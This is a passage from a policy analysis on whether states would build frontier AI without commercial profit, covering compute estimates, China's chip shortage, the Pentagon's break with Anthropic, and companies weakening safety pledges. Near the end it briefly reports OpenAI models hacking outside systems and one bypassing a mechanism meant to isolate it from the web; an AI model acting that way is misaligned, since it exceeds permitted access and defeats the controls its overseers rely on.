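| State seizes American compute | 12 | 8.2 × 10²⁸ | 205 times |
| State restarts an abandoned industry, after three years | 2.0 to 3.5 | 1.4 to 2.4 × 10²⁸ | 34 to 60 times |
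| Berg and Ho's national project, end of 2027 | 27 | 1.8 × 10²⁹ | 460 times |

It is generous to assume that production could restart at 500,000 chips a year. Nvidia reached that rate in 2023 because companies were rushing to buy, and after four idle years the engineers and specialised suppliers might have moved on to other products. But makers of phones, games consoles and ordinary servers would have kept the most advanced factories open, and a government willing to outbid them could convert production lines. The Defense Production Act already lets the US government put its orders first.

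After three years, the restarted programme could still carry out a larger training run than OpenAI's whole fleet could have managed at the end of 2025, which supports the claim that a state could build frontier AI without a commercial industry. But it would get there in about 2030, some four years later than companies did, and only if officials had kept up an Apollo-sized budget with no commercial product to show what the money might achieve. If dangerous AI needs 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, it would have enough chips some time between 2032 and 2035. If better algorithms cut that requirement a hundredfold, the shortage of chips would hardly matter.

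### What a state with fewer chips can reach

China is an example of a powerful state that can't get all the chips it wants, because the United States restricts exports of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). One obstacle is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the chip fast enough to keep it busy. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as Chinese factories supply in 2028, it would produce only about a ninth as much computing power as Nvidia.

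Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest AI data centres. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated its capacity from satellite photographs. They counted the cooling units on each roof and worked out how much heat the buildings could get rid of, which gave 286 megawatts for four AI buildings. They used Huawei's sales to estimate that the three buildings already working held about 105,000 of its Ascend 910C chips, each worth about three-quarters of an H100, and 8,000 of an older type. Together these equal about 81,000 H100s, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times as much computing power.

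On Berg and Ho's assumptions, Horinger could complete a training run of about 5.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, a little more than Grok 3 needed, or about half that if Huawei's chips had to use the slower, more precise number format. In late 2026 a single Chinese site could therefore roughly repeat the largest known training run of early 2025. The Pentagon's first request for its own computing infrastructure, for $4.2 billion, would buy a similar amount of computing power, about 75,000 H100s at Berg and Ho's prices. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request* reports that the money would come entirely from the doubtful reconciliation bill.

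Construction at Horinger has also been slow. Workers began clearing land in October 2023, and the first AI building opened in June 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). The site reached its present capacity in August 2026, at a cost of about $6.4 billion. xAI built the original Colossus in just over four months.

A 14-fold gap in computing power equals nearly two years of fourfold annual growth. Yet Schneier and Sanders put Chinese and open-source models only a few months behind American ones. Chinese developers make up some of the difference by learning from American work and some by renting computing power from foreign companies. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian summary of a South China Morning Post report, puts China's use of foreign cloud computing at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of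 2027. All the 910C chips Huawei had sold by March 2026 equal only about 690,000 H100s. A secret military project could hardly train its models on computers that foreign companies own, so the Chinese armed forces working alone would be further behind than Chinese companies are.

Chinese companies may be able to do more with domestic chips than these totals suggest. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by the delivery company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. If the claim is true, a state would not need millions of chips to train a very large model, though it might need them to train the best model.

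Horinger shows that government support and several billion dollars can't quickly replace missing chips. It doesn't show what a state can do without commerce, because Huawei is a company and the site probably serves many kinds of customer. An American tax on AI profits could end China's shortage if export controls weakened at the same time. Nvidia has $390 billion in supply commitments, according to secwatch.observer, and its latest sales forecast includes no data-centre chips for China. If its American customers stopped buying, it would have a strong reason to press for permission to sell to China. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 is about as fast as an H100, so those chips would provide about 37 times Horinger's computing power.

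## What militaries did when AI suppliers refused or were expelled

The US military has lost an important AI supplier twice. Google left a programme for analysing drone footage in 2018, and the government expelled Anthropic in 2026 after the company refused to allow two uses of its model. Both cases are rough natural experiments, because the military lost one supplier while its budget, enemies and other suppliers stayed much the same. They show only what officials do when one company refuses them and others are keen to take the work.

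### Google's departure from Project Maven

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to speed up its use of commercial AI in intelligence, and Google became its main industry partner. After thousands of Google employees protested, the company announced in June 2018 that it would not renew its contract, which gave the Pentagon several months to find a replacement.

*The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) reports that Palantir quickly took over Google's contract. The press had reported the change by December 2019, so any gap lasted less than about 18 months and was probably much shorter. Microsoft, Amazon and the image-recognition company Clarifai also worked on the programme after Google left.

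After Google withdrew, Maven became far more important to how the United States fights. The Maven Smart System, the project's main product, combines data from military sensors, data brokers and the open web, and helps staff choose targets. US forces have used it for strikes in Iraq, Syria and Iran. The withdrawal did not prevent the kind of warfare Google's employees objected to, and there is no clear sign that it caused a long delay.

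The government ended up with limited control over the system. Palantir owns the platform, even though taxpayers paid to develop it, and licenses it to the US military and its allies. The Pentagon's earlier decision to rely on contractors explains this better than Google's exit does. Toh and Mullins trace that reliance to the 1970s, when the government began to give up its own capacity to develop weapons and manage purchases.

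Google's refusal did not last either. It signed a new AI contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, and by August 2026, according to a defence official, the Pentagon had integrated a version of Google's Gemini model within four days of its commercial release.

The military could replace its Maven supplier fairly easily in 2018 because several companies could build image-recognition software, but replacing a frontier language model in 2026 was harder.

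### The uses that Anthropic refused

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and it was the first frontier model on the military's classified networks. The main facts of the dispute are in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Its terms allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", roughly the use of AI to kill without human control. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see what the military asked the model to do.

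In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions before Claude could join GenAI.mil, a platform that offers AI models to military staff. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this a general policy, ordering officials in a strategy memorandum to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous killing. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI could do with data about Americans.

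The Pentagon objected to negotiating over its operations at all. A senior official told Axios that the two categories had large grey areas and that settling individual uses with a supplier was unworkable (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, later said Anthropic had proposed that officials phone the company for permission when they needed an exception. An army would understandably dislike that arrangement, whatever it thought of the restrictions.

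Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and said the department "had many other vendors to choose from". He gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, the Pentagon would either label it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The judge later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, because they treat the company as both a danger to national security and essential.

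After Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency on 27 February to stop using the company's products, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as Defense. Hegseth announced the supply chain designation about an hour later, and the formal letter reached Anthropic on 4 March. That morning, Michael was still emailing Amodei draft contract language and said they were "very close".

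OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. It accepted use for all lawful purposes but kept some of its own safeguards. Amodei called those safeguards "safety theater" in an internal memo, but he was writing as an angry competitor, so his judgement is not strong evidence about how well they work.

### How long it took to replace Claude

Civilian agencies dropped Claude within days. The federal personnel office blocked access immediately, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. The armed forces needed months, mainly because contractors had built Claude into other systems.

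In mid-March, while American forces were using Anthropic's tools in operations against Iran, the Pentagon's chief AI officer said it would take more than a month even to begin replacing the tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Circlo reports that Palantir had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build the Maven Smart System. Some staff went back to analysing data by hand in Microsoft Excel. Joe Saunders, head of the government contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certifying replacements for classified networks could take 12 to 18 months. An expert told Scientific American that changing software inside the Pentagon can be "excruciating", and that installing even Microsoft Office takes many months.

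Some parts of the military moved faster than others. On 20 March a Marine Corps colonel told Rozouvan and Barton that the Marines would not use Claude in Maven (*US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*). But in June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems (Tech Times, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*, 2026).

The deadline moved too. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) traces the changes through internal memos:

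| Order | Applied to | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Hegseth's announcement, 27 February | The Defense Department | 27 August |
| Chief information officer's memo, early March | All department systems and defence contracts | 2 September |
| Replacement memo, 2 April | The same | 29 September |
| Air Force Research Laboratory memo, 9 July | The laboratory's contractors | 1 September |

On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other suppliers and that Maven had switched months earlier. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as saying that Maven's users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. The South Korean news site iNews24 relayed a BBC report of 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. A week later, *Palantir’s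 Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026) quoted Palantir's technology chief as saying that the change had no operational impact.

If those accounts are right, the replacement took a little over seven months, well under Saunders's estimate. Michael and Palantir both had reasons to describe it as painless. Toh and Mullins wrote in late October that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate substitute, but the reports they cite of difficulty removing Claude are from March. My best guess is that the military had replaced most of Claude's functions by October, and that nobody outside the government can tell how much performance it lost in the meantime.

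The new suppliers had a large head start because OpenAI, Google and xAI had held Pentagon contracts since July 2025. Vetting Anthropic for top-secret work had taken 18 months, so vetting a company with no clearance might have taken more than twice as long as the whole replacement did.

The Pentagon's break with Anthropic also sped up some purchases. Stone (2026), in *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals*, reports that generals and investors were calling small defence AI companies. One of them, EdgeRunner AI, had waited over a year for a Space Force contract and got it within weeks of the dispute, according to The American Bazaar. Slow procurement had evidently been holding back some military adoption, and losing a supplier gave officials a reason to hurry. But these companies are too small to replace a developer of frontier models; Smack Technologies, for example,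 had 19 employees.

The military may get little out of even a good model. An official who pays for Claude at home told Vincent that 20 minutes of work at home produced as much as four hours on government systems, where staff could not build AI agents or connect the model to their email. That is one person's estimate, but it suggests that the Pentagon's own software rules can limit its use of AI more than losing a particular supplier does.

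### The Air Force letter and the NSA's exemption

Hegseth first said that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic. Officials later narrowed the ban to using Anthropic's products on defence contracts. Many contractors complied before anyone had worked out the details. Capital Brief reports that within days of the announcement, ten companies backed by the investment firm J2 Ventures were replacing Claude in their defence work. In April the drone maker General Atomics told its suppliers to comply (*GA Supplier Notification Regarding Anthropic*, 2026).

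Finding every use of Claude was difficult because software companies use one another's products, and a contractor may not know that a program it licenses depends on an Anthropic model. The Air Force Research Laboratory's memo of 9 July gave contractors until 1 August to report every use they could find, and another month to remove them. According to Breaking Defense, the Air Force had taken a month and a half after the department's April memo to issue its own order, which was less than a page long.

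The Air Force reversed itself within a month. *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026) reports that large contractors received a letter in mid-July with the 1 September deadline, apparently the same notice or a version of it, and then a second message telling them to disregard the letter for now. No court had yet issued a final ruling against the ban. The reversal applied to contractors, while the Pentagon continued to remove Claude from its own classified systems.

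The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, never fully stopped using Anthropic's models, although it belongs to the Defense Department. In April Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, and news reports that month said the NSA had begun to use it. Senior NSA officials argued that finding and repairing flaws in the Pentagon's systems would be much harder without Mythos. The agency was also testing whether the model could break into well-protected foreign networks. A former official said that giving it up would have been "unilateral disarmament".

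The government granted the exemption despite strong political reasons to refuse it, which shows that Anthropic's commercial lead gave it some protection that its contract did not. Officials thought several models were good enough for sorting intelligence and writing software, so they could punish a supplier without losing those capabilities. For cyber operations, they believed Anthropic was ahead, and they kept using its product while the Pentagon called the company a security risk in court.

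### Where the courts and the rules stand

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the government had relied on two laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. According to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the order permanently blocks the wider blacklist but leaves the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

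The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the other law. In April it had refused to suspend the designation, reasoning that financial harm to one company mattered less than judges interfering with the supply of AI during a war. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to grant it.

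Whatever the judges decide about the blacklist, a company has no right to make the military buy its product on the company's terms. The litigation is about how severely the government may punish a refusal, which could affect what the next company does. Its board might accept the known cost of a lost contract but decide not to refuse if a designation could also scare off every customer with defence work.

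The White House has meanwhile tried to make future refusals less disruptive. In June 2026 Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which replaced the Biden administration's memorandum of October 2024. Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) describes its main terms:

- Defence and intelligence agencies had 120 days to update their purchasing rules so that they could quickly adopt models from several suppliers and depend less on any single one.
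- Contracts must ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval.
- Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, but may grant limited waivers when national security requires continued cooperation.

The White House also announced plans for secure computing facilities and a reserve of outside AI experts. The waiver would fit the NSA's use of Mythos very well.

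By May 2026 the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI and SpaceX, to put AI on its classified networks. In September, Michael said that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute with Anthropic, because that model might have fallen behind its competitors.

The rule against disabling systems seems to forbid something that Anthropic could not do. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that the company could not alter or shut down a Claude model once the military had installed it. An installed model stays the same until Anthropic trains a new one and the military tests it and installs it in place of the old one. A supplier's real power is deciding whether to deliver the next model, and the terms that Fudan University describes would not oblige a company to train one.

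### How much the military depends on the companies

The Intercept, a news site, sued the government to obtain its AI contracts and received more than 400 pages. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes agreements from July 2025 with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting", and these prototypes became the basis of the tools now on classified networks.

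All four contracts provide for the company and the military to share information, and for the company to help decide how the armed forces will use AI. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI and war, told Biddle that the terms have engineers working "in lockstep" with the department on surveillance and targeting. The Pentagon was therefore buying expertise along with the models. If the companies closed, it could keep its copies of the models, but it would have to hire the people who know how to adapt them.

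The contracts have a combined limit of $800 million, less than 2% of OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026. Their small size is the strongest evidence in these cases that removing commercial incentives would slow military adoption, because private money pays for the rest of AI development and the Pentagon has never had to replace it.

The law professor Kevin Frazier anticipated this dependence in *Avoiding a Military-AI Complex* (2024), which warned that the Biden memorandum would entrench a few large companies because smaller laboratories were too far behind to compete for the most advanced work. He wanted more competition among suppliers. NSPM-11 calls for several suppliers, but most of the plausible candidates at the frontier are the same few companies.

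Toh and Mullins go further and propose that the government rebuild its ability to develop and oversee parts of its own AI, above all the systems that collect and organise battlefield data. They accept that this would be inefficient at first and would not end commercial purchases. Rebuilding this ability would help the military cope with losing its suppliers. If governments follow this advice, any slowdown in armed forces from removing profit would therefore probably be smaller.

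### China's suppliers and open models

China's armed forces also buy AI from both state and private organisations. Cole McFaul and colleagues at Georgetown University examined more than 2,800 AI-related contract awards that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence groups and universities with military ties were prominent among the winners, but most organisations that won more than one contract were companies with no declared state ownership. Public notices leave out secret purchases, so the private share of all purchases may be smaller.

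Chinese military researchers have also used models they did not have to buy. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers, some from the army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama to answer military questions. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Meta had released the model's parameters for anyone to download, so it had no practical way to enforce the ban or take the model back. Chinese military tenders have since named models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that also releases its models' parameters.

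An army that can download a good model doesn't need the developer's consent to use it, and a later dispute can't interrupt that use. But it still needs someone to train the next model. DeepSeek, Meta and the other companies that release models fund them privately, so a worldwide collapse in commercial AI would eventually leave these armies with ageing models too, though an American tax alone would not.

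### What would change if every supplier stopped

When Google and Anthropic refused, the Pentagon bought from their competitors rather than trying to train its own frontier model. This is weak evidence against the claim that armed forces would build dangerous AI even if there were no commercial industry, because the Pentagon still had other suppliers, and buying from them was much cheaper and quicker than building a model itself.

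If every supplier stopped, the military's installed models would keep working, so officials might not notice the loss until a rival produced something better. American experts put China about six months behind, so if Chinese developers kept up their present pace, the American models would lose their lead within the first year. They would keep it longer if China's progress depends heavily on copying American work, which is an assumption in Gan's model. The NSA's fight to keep Mythos suggests that cyber agencies would be among the first to demand a replacement. If Chinese companies stopped at the same time, that pressure would be much weaker.

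Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act suggests that the government might try to compel AI companies before building its own models. An order could have given the Pentagon an unrestricted Claude quickly, but the government would probably have to pay for training the next model. A nominally private company would then be doing state-funded military research, and the resulting frontier model would effectively be military-built.

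Private profit also made it easier for the companies to refuse. Google could give up Maven without much effect on its revenue. Anthropic told the appeals court that it stood to lose contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars, possibly billions, but this was small compared with its $1.3 trillion valuation in November. A developer left with the defence ministry as its main customer could hardly refuse its demands over autonomous weapons. So a policy that removed the profit from AI without also limiting military work could slow the development of new models while removing the few restrictions that companies have placed on existing ones.

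## How companies and governments behave in the present race

The Pentagon buys models that companies build mainly for other customers, so its purchases don't explain why the companies build them so quickly. The companies may want revenue, and they may also believe, as many officials do, that the country with the best AI will have a military advantage. Removing profit would weaken the commercial motive without reducing the fear of foreign militaries.

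Much of what companies and governments do fits either explanation, because a lead in AI brings both money and power. Cases where profit and national security conflict are more informative, and several have occurred in 2026.

### How competition changed companies' safety rules

Anthropic's policy on catastrophic risk is the best-documented case. The first version, from September 2023, tied each level of AI capability to a set of safeguards. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind.

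Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to "a collective action problem". The total risk depends on every developer, so if one paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It has also made some commitments that apply only when it can be confident its competitors are doing the same.

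Company representatives were blunter with reporters. Semafor reports that one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost cites a company statement to Business Insider that blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) gave a reason besides competition: its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but that did not prove they could help someone make a weapon. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before the studies finished. Some safeguards may also be beyond any single company. Anthropic cites a RAND report that calls the highest standard of security against state hackers "currently not possible". A company with no competitors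 would have had both problems, but more time to work on them.

Anthropic fears that if a careful developer pauses, reckless ones will overtake it, but the company also writes that this has not yet happened. It weakened its rule before it had ever paused, because it expected competition to make the rule too hard to keep.

OpenAI made a similar change earlier, announcing in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. Its logic resembles Polborn's model, in which careful developers gain little from their caution once the most reckless one has exposed everyone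 to the danger. OpenAI still describes the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

The evidence on shortened testing is less clear. The Decoder noted in 2025 that OpenAI had reportedly cut its safety reviews considerably since GPT-4. OpenAI's explanation was that it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and had built automated tests that could keep up. Those tests may catch as much as the slower ones did, or they may miss problems that a patient expert would find. In September 2026 the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Basu (2026) relays that report in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* but does not say whether the executives were worried about a competitor.

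Competition has also sometimes improved safety rules. Within a few months of Anthropic's first safety policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones, which Anthropic attributes to its own example. Players in Fernández Domingos and Han's race game also tended to copy an opponent's safe moves.

Anthropic's argument for dropping its pause does not depend on profit, so it would apply equally to a non-profit laboratory whose rivals were armies. The argument would lose most of its force if a tax removed the profit from AI in every country seriously developing it and no army took over the work. If only the United States imposed the tax, any remaining American developer could still cite competition from China. A race between armed forces could even make safety measures harder to meet, because Anthropic's recommended security standard depends on the strongest attacker outside a common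 safety regime, and rival military programmes would probably be outside it.

### When companies held a model back

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to sell Mythos to the general public, because hackers could have used its cyber skills to attack critical infrastructure. It gave access to the US government and to a small group of technology companies and financial institutions whose software supports much of the internet. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable, according to tests by OpenAI and the British government's AI Security Institute, and OpenAI also restricted it to selected partners, though less tightly. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) describes both programmes. Two close rivals therefore gave up sales, which suggests that competition does not force every company to release whatever it has.

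A company gives up much less by holding back a release than by holding back development. Anthropic could still use Mythos internally and work on newer models, and by mid-June it was selling one of them, Fable 5, to the public. The restriction reduced the number of people who could misuse Mythos, but there is no sign that it delayed the next model.

Companies can also have commercial reasons to be cautious. A company whose model caused a wave of cyberattacks could lose customers and face lawsuits or strict regulation. A defence ministry has no customers to lose, and although it would have its own reasons for keeping such a model from the public, it would want to use the model against its enemies. The National Security Agency was already testing Mythos for this purpose.

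OpenAI is a less certain example. In late September its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". If Altman meant that literally, OpenAI expected stock-market investors to make caution harder, which supports the case against commercial incentives. But OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time, which would add to the commercial pressure on it even as it postponed pressure from the stock market.

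### Companies that cite China

American companies often argue that regulation would help China. In May 2026 the White House drafted an order under which developers could voluntarily give security agencies their most advanced models for testing up to 90 days before release. President Trump called off the signing on 21 May, a few hours before the ceremony. He explained that "we're leading China, we're leading everybody" and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead (Fortune, 2026).

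David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser until March, had called the president that day to object. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, who both run companies that develop advanced AI, made similar calls. Sacks reportedly feared that voluntary testing would turn into licensing and slow down releases. Kahn writes that Sacks believes both that regulation hurts American technology companies and that the United States may be in an existential race with China. Either belief would be reason enough to oppose the order, so we can't tell from this episode which one mattered more.

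The industry was also divided, with companies that had a great deal of money at stake on both sides. Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models had prompted the concern, had indicated that they supported the testing scheme.

The AI Now Institute traces the China argument back to the mid-2010s. It says industry representatives used the argument against a federal data protection law, a 2022 package of antitrust reforms and an AI accountability bill. Companies and officials now use it to seek direct investment, subsidies and export controls as well as lighter regulation, in what the institute calls the "AI arms race 2.0". OpenAI, for example, argued that allowing developers to train on copyrighted work was a matter of national security. It also threatened to move its business elsewhere if the US government did not support it enough.

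Government support now comes with fewer conditions. The AI Now Institute writes that the Biden administration wanted to clear the way for new data centres but attached a few requirements, such as using renewable energy and complying with security measures. The Trump administration dropped them. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reports that Trump again backed more data centres in September 2026.

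Officials have influenced the companies too. After the Biden administration began to treat AI as a security matter, companies that had avoided military work became more willing to do it. OpenAI changed its usage policy to permit military work, Meta offered its Llama models to the US government for national security, and in February 2025 Google dropped its long-standing ban on using its AI for weapons and surveillance. The military contracts that followed were small compared with the companies' other business. The companies may have wanted goodwill in Washington more than the contracts, since the government can also help with building permits and protection from regulation. If so, they did military work partly to protect their commercial profits, and they would have less reason to offer it without those profits.

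Chip exports are a better test of motives because national and commercial interests conflict. Restrictions on selling advanced chips abroad protect the American lead but deprive chip companies of a huge market. The AI Now Institute reports that the rules left Nvidia and Oracle "deeply unhappy", though Nvidia would presumably have welcomed them if beating China were its main concern. Nvidia has also promoted "sovereign AI", its term for countries building AI with their own infrastructure, data and staff, which requires governments to buy chips.

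The same case suggests that officials have motives of their own. They imposed the export controls against the wishes of some of the country's most valuable companies, so industry lobbying can't fully explain their worry about China. Without commercial AI, some of the lobbying would stop, but these officials would still be worried. A model developer's support for the controls would be harder to interpret than Nvidia's opposition, because the controls also hold back the developer's Chinese competitors.

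### What Washington did in June 2026

Trump signed a weaker version of the order on 2 June. It calls for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models for "up to 30 days" before developers release them to other trusted partners, as quoted in The Daily Signal's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*. Some industry officials had wanted the period cut to 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The order also states that it is not intended to create a mandatory licence.

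Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for foreign nationals. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for every customer, as Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains. In late June the government let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to some trusted American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models.

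OpenAI had meanwhile planned an open launch of GPT-5.6 for 26 June. At the government's request, it offered the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI was working with the government to make the model generally available as fast as it could. By 8 July the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* sets out this sequence and concludes that the framework is voluntary "in name only". The centre often criticises Trump, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank usually friendlier to the technology industry, reaches the same conclusion.

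Accounts of the government's motive differ. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman (2026), in *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, report concerns that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere could misuse advanced models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had spent two weeks making sure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026). A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* doubts that the model seriously frightened officials, and sees the controls as part of the administration's continuing feud with Anthropic over military uses of Claude. The government's similar request to OpenAI is some evidence against that reading, although Anthropic received an order rather than a request.

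There was also political pressure, so some of what looks like a military motive may have been a response to voters. In the week of the cancelled signing, more than 60 Trump loyalists published a letter urging the president to test and approve powerful models before release. In a poll of Republican voters by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, 87% wanted the government to be able to block models that threatened national security.

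In June the companies wanted to release their models quickly, but officials delayed them, which reduced both companies' sales. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that such limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. The delays are fairly good evidence that the rush to release models comes from commerce, because if military rivalry mainly set the pace of AI, we would expect officials to urge the companies on.

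This is much weaker evidence about the rush to develop AI models. The delays lasted 18 days for Fable and about 12 for GPT-5.6, and the restrictions covered only access to finished models, so Anthropic and OpenAI could keep training new ones. The order would also let officials see new models before most customers do. A government that fears its rivals has reason to want the best model built and to keep it from everyone else. If nobody could profit from selling AI, models would spread more slowly, but governments would still have that reason to build them.

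Security officials have been gaining influence over AI policy even while the commercial industry thrives. While the administration was drafting the May order, intelligence agencies competed with the Commerce Department for control of model testing. In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The vice president and the treasury secretary are also members, so economic concerns are represented too. If commercial AI collapsed, the intelligence agencies would already be well placed to argue for a state programme.

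### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia joined Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the president's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that it recommends to frontier developers:

- Internal controls should monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and stop it from breaking into other systems.
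- A team inside the company should check that those controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- An independent outside auditor should check the controls as well.
- An independent committee of the board should receive reports from all of these groups.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord has no penalties and sets no limit on the speed of development. Trump called it "morally binding". Deutscher (2026) notes in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the signatories already followed several of the accord's recommendations, and that existing controls had not always worked. An OpenAI model involved in a breach of the AI company Hugging Face had bypassed a mechanism meant to isolate it from the web.

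Auditing could still make development safer. But the accord does not address Anthropic's stated reason for dropping the pause, because a company that honours every clause can still lose its lead to a faster one. Basu reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has advocated slower development, called the accord only "a start". The text acknowledges that laws might eventually follow.

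Both motives could explain why the accord has no speed limit. In a leaked prospectus that surfaced the same week, Anthropic described a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A binding limit would have put at risk both that valuation and the lead over China that Trump had cited in May.

Companies would probably find a limit easier to accept if less profit were at stake. Officials who feared China would still have that reason to refuse one, and an accord of this kind would not restrain them anyway, because it covers companies but not a government's own projects.

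### Military spending since 2021

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), the defence analyst Paul Scharre argued that military rivalry had not shown up in military budgets. He used a test from the political scientist Michael Wallace, who defined an arms race as unusually fast growth in the military spending of two or more comparable rivals, caused by their rivalry rather than by events at home. Military budgets ordinarily grow by 4% or 5% a year after inflation, but in an arms race they grow by more than 10%, and sometimes by 20% to 25%.

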